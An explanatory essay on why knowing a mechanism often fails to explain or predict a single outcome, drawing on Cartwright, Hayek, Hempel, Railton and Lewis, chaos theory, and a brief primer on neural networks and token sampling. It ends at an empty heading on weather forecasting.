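# The limits of explaining single instances of complex phenomena

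## What is the difference between explaining a mechanism and explaining one outcome?

Scientists can often explain how a kind of phenomenon regularly comes about without being able to explain why one instance of it turned out as it did. Meteorologists, for example, know how thunderstorms form but may be unable to say why a storm broke over one village rather than the next. Philosophers of science, economists, physicists and, more recently, researchers who study large neural networks have asked why this gap exists and how far anyone can close it.

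A standard example is a banknote in the wind. Otto Neurath, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, remarked in 1933 that a physicist who has to specify where in St Stephen's Square a windblown thousand-dollar bill will land may predict less well than a behaviourist psychologist who has to forecast a conditioning experiment. Cartwright (1994) discusses this example in *Fundamentalism vs the Patchwork of Laws*. Physicists know that gravity pulls on the note, that moving air pushes it, and that Newton's second law relates force to acceleration, but in practice nobody can derive the landing place from this knowledge. Cartwright says an expert in fluid dynamics would begin by complaining that the problem is ill defined. It does not specify whether the note is folded or flat, whether it is crisp or crumpled, or how long it is relative to its width, and these are only the missing details about the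 note itself.

A mechanism is the set of parts, activities and rules that regularly produces a kind of phenomenon. Here it consists of paper, air, gravity and the laws of motion. A particular outcome is what happened on one occasion, for instance that this note came to rest against that lamp post at ten past three. The initial conditions are the state of everything relevant at the start, including the creases in the paper and the velocity of the air at each point in the square. A process is deterministic if its exact present state fixes its later states, so that two runs from exactly the same initial conditions end in the same way. Determinism is a property of the process and implies nothing about what anyone knows, so the wind could be deterministic even if no forecaster could predict it.

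A prediction has to be made before the outcome, while an explanation after the fact can start from the outcome and use information that no forecaster had. Suppose that someone filmed the square. The film might show a gust from a side street lifting the note over a parked van and into the lamp post. Nobody could have predicted that, but the film would explain a good deal about why the note is where it is. So three claims about an outcome need separate evidence: that nobody could have predicted it, that nobody can find its causes afterwards, and that no short account of those causes exists. The first is true of the banknote, but the film would be evidence against the second. Whether a short account exists depends on the question. "The lamp post stopped it" may be enough to explain why the note travelled no further, but an account of every flutter would be about as long as a full record of the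 flight.

### Does the physics cover the banknote at all?

Cartwright denies that anyone has good grounds for the common view that the laws of mechanics settle where the banknote lands, and that only ignorance of detail keeps anyone from working it out. To apply F = ma, a physicist must first describe the situation with a model for which mechanics supplies a force function. Treating the note as an unsupported object near the earth is a partial model, which gives the force of gravity. Cartwright holds that mechanics has no such model for the wind. One could object that wind consists of millions of particles, which must exert forces on the paper. She thinks this begs the question until someone has a well-fitting molecular model of the wind, systematic rules for assigning forces to it, and a calculation that gives the right motion. She also doesn't count the success of aeroplanes as evidence,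 because engineers build them to fit models that they know work, whereas the banknote "comes as it comes".

Hoefer's *For Fundamentalism* defends the ordinary view. A hydrogen atom in a spectrometer is plausibly much the same as one floating in a living room, and if mathematical laws govern it in the laboratory, the simplest hypothesis is that they govern it everywhere. He argues that trusting a law only where someone has already built the model comes close to refusing to generalise at all, and that anyone who demands the full calculation for a banknote or an engine cylinder is demanding a reduction of everything to physics, which believers in universal laws never promised. But Hoefer does not think today's textbooks contain the universal laws. He considers quantum mechanics and general relativity false, though close to the truth in certain domains, and admits that Cartwright's view would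 be the more accurate if physics had nothing better to come. Cartwright replies that atoms in different places undergo different influences, and that a law carries over only where the theory's concepts can describe all the relevant ones.

Neither position helps the forecaster in the square, since Hoefer expressly gives up hope of deriving such cases one by one. But they differ on what the physicist lacks. If Hoefer is right, it is facts and the means to calculate with them, but if she is right, it may be a theory.

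### Hayek's explanation of the principle

The economist Friedrich Hayek worked on this problem from the early 1950s. He opens his essay *Degrees of Explanation* (1955) by complaining that discussion of scientific method had followed classical physics almost entirely. He argued that other sciences might need other procedures because the situation in their fields differs, not because they are less advanced. In economics or evolutionary biology, a theorist can often give what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, which explains how a kind of phenomenon arises without deriving the individual events. The corresponding forecast is a pattern prediction, which gives the range or form of the outcomes but not which of them will occur.

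Hayek made the idea more exact in "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), which the philosopher Scheall examines closely in *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* (2015). An algebraic equation defines a class of patterns, and substituting numbers for the letters picks out one member of the class. For example, the equation x² + y² = r² specifies that a curve is a circle but not how large it is. Hayek thought that in many fields investigators may never have the numbers, in which case the algebra is the final result. His favourite example was Darwin's theory of natural selection, which he thought of great value even though it describes a general pattern whose details nobody can ever fill in. Another example was the equations of general economic equilibrium. In theory they give the price of every commodity, but Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of equilibrium theory, called it absurd to suppose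 that anyone could ascertain all the data.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) used Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganised and organised complexity to explain why averages cannot always replace missing facts. When complexity is unorganised, as among the molecules of a gas, a theorist can use relative frequencies instead of facts about each element. In organised complexity, the result also depends on how the individual elements connect with one another, so deriving a specific event requires full information about each of them. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 essay, repeats his example that someone without access to the code running on a population of computers can learn little from statistics about them. Hayek considered prices a case of organised complexity because they depend on what each market participant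 happens to know, and no observer can collect all of that knowledge.

The lecture also gives the everyday example of a ball game between a few people of about equal skill. An observer who knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can find out those facts. An observer who knows the rules of various games can still tell very soon which one they are playing and what kinds of action to expect.

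Hayek thought the only difficulty in predicting a particular outcome was gathering the facts, and that modern computers should then make it easy to insert them into the formulae and derive a prediction. This is the weakest part of his account, because some deterministic processes magnify even the smallest error in the data, at a rate measured by the Lyapunov exponent, and for others nobody can work out the result with much less work than running the process itself. He had finished the 1964 essay in 1961, two years before the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published the paper from which chaos theory grew.

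### Missing data and missing theory

Hayek stressed what Scheall calls the "data problem", in which the theorist has an adequate model but cannot fill in the values. Scheall argues that Hayek's writings also imply a "theory problem", which Hayek never worked out. In this case the model itself has gaps, so it would not determine the outcome even if every value were available. The evidence includes a 1956 essay on specialisation, in which Hayek observed that concrete reality does not divide along disciplinary lines. The collapse of a bank, for example, may depend on economic, legal and psychological factors together, and perhaps on something that no existing discipline studies.

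Scheall grades predictions by how much they exclude, to show how the two problems combine. A prediction has degree 1 if it rules out every possible event in its domain except one, and degree 0 if it rules out nothing. If a theory needs p parameters to fix an event, a scientist who has identified all p and knows their values can make a prediction of degree 1. If she knows none of the values, she can still make a pattern prediction, whose degree is between 0 and 1 and rises with each value she learns. With one parameter removed, the theory describes a pattern with at least one part missing. Removing more parameters takes away more of the pattern, until the theory reaches a minimum of p − n parameters, below which it has no empirical content. Parameters also differ in importance, so a scientist may be able to predict more by knowing a few important ones than by knowing many minor ones. She must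 also know how the parameters connect.

The scale includes no method of measurement. A complete theory without any data gives the whole pattern and no details, while a fragment of a theory with all of its data gives every detail of part of the pattern. Scheall concludes that no abstract argument can settle which of them rules out more, and he accepts that his own account is therefore only an explanation of the principle. Distinguishing theory problems from data problems is still useful, because better measurement does not help a model that omits the deciding factor. In the banknote example, the ideal physics Hoefer hopes for would leave the forecaster with a data problem, while on Cartwright's view mechanics has a theory problem that no amount of measurement will solve.

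In a postscript to the 1964 essay, Hayek wrote that in a complex system one can hold all other parameters constant and call a change in one variable the cause of a change in another, but that this "law" changes whenever any of the other parameters does. Scheall reads him as saying that, strictly, the cause of an order is the whole network of parameters and values. Taken literally, this would rule out any short causal answer about a complex event, which seems too strong. As Hayek said, a relation that holds for only one set of values makes a poor general law. But someone who asks about a single event wants to know what made a difference given everything else as it was, and one set of values is enough to answer that.

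### Can a pattern prediction be wrong?

A forecast that leaves most things open is hard to refute. Karl Popper, whose test for separating science from non-science Hayek endorsed, required theories to be refutable and preferred those that are easier to refute. He considered the hypothesis that a planet moves in a circle better, before any testing, than the hypothesis that it moves in an ellipse, because fewer measurements can refute the circle. By that standard, Hayek's pattern predictions look weak. The introduction *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena* presents Hayek as facing a hard choice between point-by-point testability and insight into complex phenomena, and as willing to give up some testability.

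Hayek replied that a pattern prediction still rules something out. His theory of unemployment gave no figures for wages, but he said it would be proved false if wages rose across the whole economy while the quantity of money stayed the same and no unemployment followed. He called such predictions a second best and preferred them to a pretence of exact knowledge that was likely to be false. Scheall restates the point in terms of degree. Any prediction of a degree above 0 rules out some events, and observing one of them counts against the theory. This evidence is not conclusive, because a defender can always blame the instruments or some side assumption, but the same is true in physics.

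Falling objects make it easier to see how much a pattern can exclude. *Coins falling in water* gives the distribution of landing places for coins that sink in different ways. A coin that sinks steadily most likely lands directly below the release point, with little scatter. Tumbling coins land in a ring around that point, and the centre is one of the least likely places. Coins that fall chaotically scatter widely in every direction. The ring does not predict where one tumbling coin will land, but a heap of tumbling coins in the centre would refute it. Some of the findings also constrain single drops. A coin in steady or fluttering fall never flips, so it lands with the same side up as when it was released.

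Hayek's reply is logically sound, but its force varies with the case. Anyone can drop a coin a thousand times, but an economy has only one history. Hayek conceded that complexity makes it harder to eliminate bad theories. He also conceded that nobody could statistically test his claim about wages, prices and unemployment, because nobody can measure how far actual prices are from their equilibrium. A defender can attribute almost any failed forecast to a circumstance that no one recorded. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena* also suggests that he may have conceded more to his critics than he needed to. Chaos theorists cannot forecast the distant state of a chaotic system, but they can calculate where the boundary between ordered and disordered behaviour lies, and an experimenter can test that prediction as strictly as Popper required.

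Even a pattern that passes strict tests supports only the explanation of the mechanism. Many initial conditions fit the same ring of coins, so we can't tell from the ring which of them sent one coin to the left.

### Five sources of the gap

Unrecorded facts are only one reason why knowledge of a mechanism may fail to reach a particular outcome. Five reasons recur across the sciences, often several at once:

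- Detail may be missing, because nobody measured, or nobody could measure, the facts on which the outcome depended.
- Chance may enter the process itself, as most physicists believe it does in radioactive decay, so that even the exact present state leaves more than one outcome open.
- The process may show sensitive dependence, the growth of tiny differences in starting state into large differences in outcome.
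- There may be no shortcut, so that someone who knows the rules and the starting state exactly still has to run the process, or do about as much work, to learn the result.
- The causes may be too many and too small, with thousands of contributions adding up to the outcome and none of them large enough to count as the reason for it.

An outcome can be hard to explain because the process behind it has no shortcut or because details are missing, and these two reasons support different conclusions. A computer can log every step of a program that has no shortcut, so all the causes of the result are recorded, but the log is far too long to serve as a short account. By contrast, a house fire may have had one simple cause that a sentence could state, but nobody can find it because the fire destroyed the evidence. Calling such cases irreducibly complex is unrelated to the "irreducible complexity"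 argument against evolution, whose proponents claim that certain biological structures could not have arisen by small steps.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, and a large network has many billions of them. Engineers set the weights by training rather than by hand. The training procedure runs the network on examples, measures the error in its outputs, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Engineers can therefore know the procedure completely and read every weight without knowing what any one weight contributes to an answer.

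A language model is a neural network that works on text in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. From the text so far, it computes a score for every token that could come next. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the choice favors high-scoring tokens. The probability of a token with score s is proportional to exp(s/T). If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, the one with the higher score has a probability of about 73% at T = 1, 88% at T = 0.5 and 62% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the higher-scoring token is chosen almost every time. At ordinary temperatures, the same model can answer the same question differently each time, even though its weights haven't changed.

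## Can an event be explained if it could not have been predicted?

The film of the banknote seems to explain a landing that nobody could have predicted. But the philosopher Carl Hempel, whose account of scientific explanation was the most influential of the twentieth century, held in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965) that an adequate explanation of an event contains information that would have been enough to predict the event, had it been available in time. His critics disagreed with him and with one another, mostly about chance events.

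### Hempel's two models

In a deductive-nomological explanation ("nomological" means roughly "involving laws"), statements of particular facts C₁, …, Cₖ and general laws L₁, …, Lᵣ together logically imply a sentence E that describes the event. Hempel uses an example from John Dewey, who noticed while washing dishes that soap bubbles came out from under upturned glasses, grew for a while and then shrank back. The glasses had come out of hot suds and trapped cool air, and a soapy film sealed their rims. Given the gas laws and the laws of heat exchange, the air had to warm and expand, and then contract as the glass cooled. The general statements in such an explanation must be laws. If every member of a school board just happens to be bald, Harry Smith's membership does not explain his baldness.

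Since the premises imply E, anyone who had known them beforehand could have predicted the bubbles. Hempel can still allow for explanations of events that nobody was in a position to foresee, because the premises may include facts that nobody could have known in advance. He points out that even astronomers can't forecast from the present state alone, because they must also assume that nothing, such as an unexpected comet, will disturb the planets. The film of the banknote supplies this kind of information for the whole flight. Hempel also accepts that the event itself may be the only evidence for part of its explanation. Michael Scriven, one of his main critics, gave the example of a collapsed bridge. Investigators rule out overloading and outside damage, find signs of metal fatigue, and conclude that the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down, which they know only because it fell.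 Hempel replies that anyone who had known how severe the fatigue was could have predicted the collapse.

The reverse claim, that whatever predicts an event also explains it, is much weaker, and Hempel himself considered it open to question. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, gives the example of a falling barometer, which is a good basis for forecasting a storm but does not cause one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes a similar problem. One can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, but the shadow does not explain the height. Many philosophers concluded that Hempel had left out causation.

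Hempel proposed a second, inductive-statistical model for laws that give only probabilities. In his example, John Jones has a severe streptococcal infection, takes penicillin and recovers. Penicillin does not always work, but if the probability of recovery after such treatment is close to 1, the premises strongly support the conclusion that Jones would recover. Hempel counts this as an explanation because he holds that an acceptable answer to "why did this happen?" must show that the event was to be expected, either with certainty or with high probability.

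This creates two difficulties. One is that the probability depends on how we classify the case. Railton imagines that 99% of people with glandular fever develop swollen lymph glands, but that patients who did not have the swelling in an earlier attack have a 90% chance of avoiding it again. The 99% figure seems to explain Jones's swollen glands until his records show that he is one of these patients. Hempel's rule is to use the narrowest relevant class that current knowledge supports. By that rule, the swelling was unlikely and has no explanation, even though only his doctors' knowledge has changed.

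The other difficulty is that an event may be explicable when described roughly but not when described exactly. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails has a probability of 1/1,024. Hempel shows that the laws of chance then explain, with a probability of 1,023/1,024 in each case, why any given one of the other 1,023 sequences did not occur. But if none of them occurred, the actual sequence must have, and its probability was only 1/1,024. Hempel accepts this as an unavoidable feature of statistical explanation. The laws of chance may therefore explain why there were some tails but not why the exact sequence occurred, and people who ask about a particular outcome usually want the exact one explained.

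### Paresis and the lottery ticket

Scriven's best-known counterexample is paresis, or general paralysis, a brain disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis. Most of them never get it. An early twentieth-century psychiatry text, *Parenchymatous Invasion General Paralysis Etiology*, put the proportion who do at "probably not over 5%". A doctor who knew only that a patient had syphilis should therefore have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis. If the patient does develop it, Scriven argued, the syphilis explains it, since nothing else causes the disease.

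Hempel answered that a necessary condition is not usually an explanation. Only someone with a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, but nobody would explain a man's win by pointing out that he had bought one.

The comparison with a ticket is only partly fair. A ticket makes its holder eligible, whereas syphilis bacteria invade the brain, and by 1913 researchers had found them in the brains of patients with paresis. A pathologist who finds them learns something about what damaged the tissue, even if no one could have predicted the damage. But Hempel is right that the infection does not explain why this patient fell ill when most infected people did not. The psychiatry text calls this the most important open question and considers an inherited predisposition. If such a hidden factor exists, doctors have a data problem or a theory problem, in the terms Scheall applied to Hayek. If none exists,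 even complete information would not determine which patients fall ill.

### One radioactive atom

A uranium-238 nucleus can decay by emitting an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. According to the dominant interpretation of quantum mechanics, no hidden fact about the nucleus settles when it will do so. As Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, puts the point, two nuclei may be in the same physical state and the same surroundings, and yet one decays during some period while the other does not. The probability that a nucleus decays within a time t is

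P(t) = 1 − exp(−λt),

where λ, the decay constant, is 1 divided by the mean life. For uranium-238 the mean life is about 6.5 billion years, so the chance that a given nucleus decays in a given year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. It does not rise as the nucleus gets older.

Suppose one such nucleus decays this year. By Hempel's standard, the decay has no explanation, because it was extremely improbable. But the chance of decay within 30 billion years is about 99%, so he could explain why a nucleus decayed at some time during such a period. The philosopher N. R. Hanson had claimed that quantum theory completely explains a single decay after the fact. Hempel replied that the explanation is circular if it includes the fact that the decay happened, and that without this fact, the earlier conditions and the laws give the decay only a probability.

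In 1969 Richard Jeffrey rejected the demand for high probability. He thought that in such cases we understand the process, and that "the explanation is the same no matter what the outcome". He made an exception for events so probable that we can treat them as certain in any practical decision. Railton sees no reason for the exception. On a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black, the same mechanism produces both outcomes, so it would be strange if we could explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black. Hempel's position is stranger still. Each individual stop has a probability of only 1/100, so he could explain why the wheel stopped on red but never why it stopped at a particular red place.

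Wesley Salmon replaced the requirement of high probability with one of relevance. In his statistical-relevance model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a factor C is relevant to an outcome B within a class A if P(B | A and C) differs from P(B | A). To explain why one member of A has B, an investigator divides A into groups by all the relevant factors, until no further factor would change the probability within a group. The investigator then states the probability of B in each group and which group this member belongs to. If patients with treatable strep who take penicillin have a 20% chance of a quick recovery, the same information explains why one of them recovers quickly and why another does not. Salmon knew that many would find this hard to accept, but he reasoned that once the account includes every relevant factor, nothing remains that distinguishes the two patients.

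That reasoning works only if the list of factors is complete. This is plausible for uranium but not for strep, because two patients in the same group differ in many unmeasured ways. Someone who calls an infection "just chance" may only mean that nobody has looked for other factors.

Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepted most of Jeffrey's and Salmon's criticisms but still held that an explanation must make the event probable. He thought this probability had to be an objective feature of the set-up, since people's expectations do not explain why coins land tails. On his account, a fair coin's disposition explains why ten tosses gave at least one tail, which had a chance of 1,023/1,024. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a more radical possibility, that quantum mechanics explains the probability of a decay but never the decay itself. On this view, Jeffrey and Salmon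 described a real understanding of the mechanism, but not of the single event.

### Railton's probabilistic model

Railton tries to show how the theory can apply to the single decay. He first derives the decay law from quantum mechanics. An alpha particle in uranium-238 has an energy of about 4.2 million electronvolts, and the barrier around the nucleus is 24.2 million electronvolts high. In classical physics the particle could never escape, but quantum theory gives it a small probability of "tunnelling" through. Railton then applies the law to this nucleus and deduces its probability of decaying in the period. Finally, he adds in parentheses that the nucleus did decay.

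The last step does not follow from the others, and Railton thinks it should not, since an event that followed from earlier facts would not be a matter of chance. He thinks explanations are accounts of how something came about, and need not be arguments. In this case, the account is that there was a small physical possibility of decay, and decay happened to occur. The parenthesis also allows the account to explain later events, such as a mark on a photographic plate beside the uranium, which an actual decay explains but a mere probability of decay does not.

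On this model, whether an explanation is correct also doesn't depend on what anyone knows. If uranium nuclei turned out to come in two kinds with different probabilities of decay, the old explanation would be false because its law would be false. A cause can also belong in an explanation without making the outcome more likely. Railton describes a gardener who sprays milkweed with a herbicide that cuts each plant's chance of surviving the next day from 99.99% to 5%. One plant survives. A correct explanation has to mention the spraying, because the plant's survival came about through that 5% chance.

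Most explanations people give are far shorter than a complete explanation, which Railton calls an "ideal explanatory text". For an event with a causal history, this text would contain every link in that history, the mechanisms involved and derivations of all the laws, and it could be infinitely long. Scientists never write one, but Railton says they aim to be able to supply any part of it on request. He counts a remark as explanatory to the extent that it gives correct information about the text. "The Geiger counter is clicking because that rock contains uranium" supplies very little of the text, but it supplies a central part. An event can therefore have a good short explanation even if nobody could write down its complete explanation.

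Statistics can be informative in this way even about deterministic processes. In classical physics the molecules of a gas move deterministically, so the ideal text for the state of one gas would be the history of all its molecules. A statistical argument that gases spend nearly all their time near equilibrium leaves out that history, but it identifies an important feature of the process, that almost any starting arrangement leads to the same large-scale result.

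### Do higher probabilities explain better?

In *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* (2000), Strevens uses evidence from statistical physics to challenge the view that the size of a probability makes no difference to how well it explains an event. He argues that physicists do not in practice treat all probabilities alike. For example, statistical physics makes it overwhelmingly probable that a gas will spread through a box, and this seems a very good explanation of why it does. The same theory allows all the molecules to gather in one corner as an extremely rare accident, but few physicists would find that explanation as satisfying. Strevens blames the opposing view on too poor a conception of probabilistic processes and on the assumption that all probabilistic explanations have the same form.

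Part of that dissatisfaction may come from doubt that the explanation is correct. A physicist who saw the gas gather in a corner would suspect that the theory was wrong or the box was faulty. Railton had already noted that an explanation gains more support from an event if it made that event probable, and he warned against mistaking this support for a better explanation of the event. Support and explanatory quality are hard to separate, because the argument is partly about how well a hypothesis would explain the evidence if it were true. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, identifies this as the central question in the debate over the position that Strevens and Bradford Skow defend.

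The answer may vary with the kind of process. The gas was very likely to spread because the details hardly matter, and knowing this is part of understanding why it spread. A uranium nucleus, by contrast, is more likely to decay over a longer period only because it has more time to do so. So even if Strevens is right about gases, an improbable decay may be explained just as well as a probable one.

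Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, disputes the common view that chances exist only where the fundamental laws do not fully determine the future. If she is right, a coin toss could have a real chance of landing heads even in a deterministic world. But its exact starting state would still determine how it landed, so there would be another explanation besides the one that cites the chance.

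### Causes that do not guarantee their effects

Hempel and many of his critics assumed that we understand causes through laws or probabilities. In her 1971 lecture *Causality and Determination*, Elizabeth Anscombe attacked a related assumption, that a cause makes its effect necessary. Suppose you catch a contagious disease after contact with only one person who has it. We conclude that you caught it from that person. Yet if you had asked a doctor after the contact whether you would fall ill, the doctor could probably have answered only "maybe". For Anscombe, the core of causation is that the effect comes from the cause, which does not imply that the same cause always has the same effect.

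Anscombe borrows another example from the physicist Richard Feynman. A bomb is wired to a Geiger counter beside some radioactive material, and will explode if the counter reaches a certain reading. Whether it does is undetermined. If the bomb explodes, the radioactive material caused the explosion but did not make it inevitable. A determinist can still insist that some hidden difference always settles such outcomes, and Anscombe's argument does not refute this. But it shows that we can know what caused an event without first knowing whether determinism is true, which is most of what Scriven's argument about paresis needed.

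Her examples are singular causal claims, which say that one particular event caused another. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, and it can be true even if a particular smoker's cancer had a different cause. Scriven argued that singular claims can explain by themselves. If his knee hits the desk and the inkwell falls over, he knows why it fell, even if he can't state any law about knees and inkwells. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hempel replied that anyone who says "caused" tacitly claims that such a law exists. Without one, he thought, the speaker has only reported that one event followed another.

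Stuart Glennan's work on "ephemeral mechanisms" (2010) offers a position between them. Philosophers of biology usually discuss stable mechanisms, such as the heart. An ephemeral mechanism is an arrangement of parts that comes together by chance or through outside circumstances, lasts a short time, and need never occur again. Glennan's example is the death of the literary critic Roland Barthes, who was struck by a laundry van while walking home from a lunch with François Mitterrand. No law connects lunches with fatal accidents, but each step, such as the impact of a moving van on a human body, is a kind of interaction that happens in regular ways. Hempel is right to look for regularity, but it is found in the individual interactions, and the whole sequence may happen only once. The banknote's flight past the van and into the lamp post would be another such sequence.

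This stretches the idea of a mechanism considerably. Nielsen, in *The Limits of New Mechanism as a General Theory of Scientific Explanation*, notes that philosophers in this tradition often link explanation to manipulation, so that someone who can explain a phenomenon could, in ideal circumstances, use that knowledge to change it. Nobody can go back and change Barthes's walk home, so the claim that the van's path mattered is a claim about what would have happened if the van had taken another route. Evidence for it has to come from other accidents involving vans and pedestrians, or from general knowledge of how bodies are injured. For many events, such evidence can establish only how probable it is that one factor was the cause.

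### "Why this one?"

David Lewis proposed in "Causal Explanation" (1986) that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. A car crash may result from an icy road, a worn tyre, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has its own causes. Nobody could list all these causes, but an explanation can be correct even if it leaves out almost all of them. Which ones are worth giving depends on what the questioner wants to know.

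A contrastive question ("why this rather than that?") narrows the range of relevant answers. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, adapts an example from Skow. Someone who asks why *Adam* ate the apple may want to hear that nobody else was there, while someone who asks why he ate the *apple* may want to hear that there was also pie, but Adam was watching his diet. Räz denies that every request for an explanation must include a contrast, and he applies the distinction to computer predictions. A person rejected by a program can ask why she got this result, or which small change to her data would have reversed it.

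Lewis also explained that a good answer to a contrastive question must cite something in the history of the actual event that would not have been in the history of the alternatives. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University had invited him. That invitation would not have been part of the history of a trip to any of the other places.

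When an outcome is a matter of chance, there may be no difference that explains why it happened in one case and not in another. Suppose a uranium-238 nucleus decayed this year. We can say that it decayed because it was unstable and its alpha particle tunnelled through the barrier. This is informative, since it rules out other causes, such as another particle striking the nucleus and breaking it apart. We can also explain why this nucleus decayed rather than a lead-206 nucleus next to it, because lead-206 is stable. But if the neighbour is another uranium-238 nucleus in the same state, nothing in the history of either explains why only one decayed. Nor is there a reason why it decayed this year rather than last, since its chance of decaying was the same in both years.

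Lewis concluded that we can explain chance events but can never explain why a chance process had one of its possible outcomes rather than another. Railton reached the same conclusion. In such a case, he said, "there is simply nothing more to be known", and even the ideal explanatory text would contain no answer.

Paresis fits the same pattern, though chance may not be involved. If one man has paresis and his brother does not, syphilis explains the difference if the brother never had it. If both had syphilis, the infection does not explain the difference, though some unknown fact about their bodies might. Scriven and Hempel were partly arguing about different questions, and each was right about one of them.

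### A limit on prediction or on explanation?

The strictest view is the "modal" conception of explanation that Salmon discusses in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, on which the explanatory facts must show that the event had to happen. This seems to rule out explaining any chance event, and Salmon thought such a restriction untenable when physics suggests that the world is indeterministic. Hempel and Mellor rule out explanation only for events that were not probable enough. The proposal that quantum mechanics explains only probabilities rules it out for every chance outcome. Jeffrey comes close to that proposal outside his exceptional cases, since he was reluctant to say that we know why a chance outcome occurred. For Strevens, a low probability makes an explanation worse but does not necessarily rule it out.

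Scriven, Anscombe and Glennan hold that an unpredictable event can be explained, because we can identify what produced it even if the same causes might have produced something else. Salmon's relevance model and the accounts of Railton and Lewis also allow an explanation when the question is simply why the event happened. But Railton and Lewis hold that we cannot explain why a chance process had one outcome rather than another. Their position is the most convincing, because it lets us explain a single decay using what physicists know about it, without inventing a reason for its timing.

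That stricter limit applies only if the process is truly random. If the wind in St Stephen's Square is deterministic, the banknote could have reached a different lamp post only if something about the air or the paper had been different beforehand. There is then a reason why it stopped at this one, even if the difference would have been far too small to measure.

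## How does chaos limit what can be said about a single outcome?

In a process with sensitive dependence, such as the wind that carries the banknote, tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, reports wide agreement that a chaotic process must also be irregular, meaning that any small cluster of starting states eventually spreads into every region the system can occupy. Repeatedly doubling a number, for example, drives neighbouring numbers apart but is not chaotic, because the numbers only get bigger.

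### The prediction horizon

Suppose two copies of a chaotic system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart. On average, the distance between them after a time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ exp(λt),

where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the average exponential rate at which nearby states move apart. The formula holds only while the distance is small, because the copies can't get further apart than the system's whole range. If a forecaster can accept an error of at most Δ, the forecast stops being useful at the time T when δ₀ exp(λT) = Δ. Taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

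T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀).

The initial error is inside a logarithm, so each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same fixed amount of time.

The logistic map, x → 4x(1 − x), is a simple example. It turns any number between 0 and 1 into a number in the same range. One step multiplies a small error by |4 − 8x|, which is nearly 4 at the ends of the range and 0 in the middle. For almost every starting value, the logarithm of this factor averages ln 2 over a long run, so λ = ln 2 and the error typically doubles at each step. (One exception is 0, which the rule leaves unchanged, so the factor is always 4.) For starting values of 0.1 and 0.1001 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a horizon of ln(1,000)/ln 2, or about ten steps. The two sequences reach 0.148 and 0.049 after ten steps, and 0.504 and 0.188 after eleven.

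With the same tolerance, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a horizon of about 30 steps, and an error of 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the precision of ordinary computer arithmetic, gives about 50. A millionfold better measurement therefore extends the forecast by only 20 steps. But a precise enough measurement could extend it to any step, so Hayek's remedy of collecting more facts still works for the logistic map, although each extension multiplies the precision required.

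### Lorenz's two results

In 1963 Edward Lorenz published a model of a fluid heated from below, which he had simplified to three equations:

dx/dt = σ(y − x)
dy/dt = rx − y − xz
dz/dt = xy − bz

In Lorenz's three-equation model with σ = 10, r = 28 and b = 8/3, nearly identical starting points soon lead to quite different paths. Lorenz had already seen this in an earlier weather model, when he restarted a run from a printed value of 0.506 instead of 0.506127. In the three-equation model, as in the logistic map, a better measurement always extends the forecast.

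His 1969 argument was more pessimistic. The atmosphere contains eddies of many sizes, from gusts to weather systems thousands of kilometres across. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils the forecast of slightly larger ones, and so on upwards. Small eddies also turn over faster than large ones, so errors pass through them quickly. Suppose an error takes a time τ to spread to the largest eddies from eddies half their size. In one standard description of turbulence, turnover time is proportional to size to the power 2/3, so each halving of size multiplies the time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. An error that starts in arbitrarily small eddies then reaches the largest after

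τ(1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = τ/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7τ.

A forecaster who measures smaller and smaller eddies extends the forecast by 0.63τ, then 0.40τ, then 0.25τ, but the total never exceeds 2.7τ. In the logistic map, by contrast, each halving of the error extends the forecast by one step. In real air, the series ends because viscosity smooths out the smallest eddies, but by then each further term would add about a second or less.

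The sum of the turnover times is finite only if they shrink fast enough as the scale gets smaller. On the largest scales of the atmosphere they hardly shrink, because the energy of the motion also falls steeply. Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, note that observed energy falls less steeply at scales below about 400 km, which is where Lorenz's argument applies. They reserve the name "butterfly effect" for this many-scale process, although most people use it for sensitive dependence in general.

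### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

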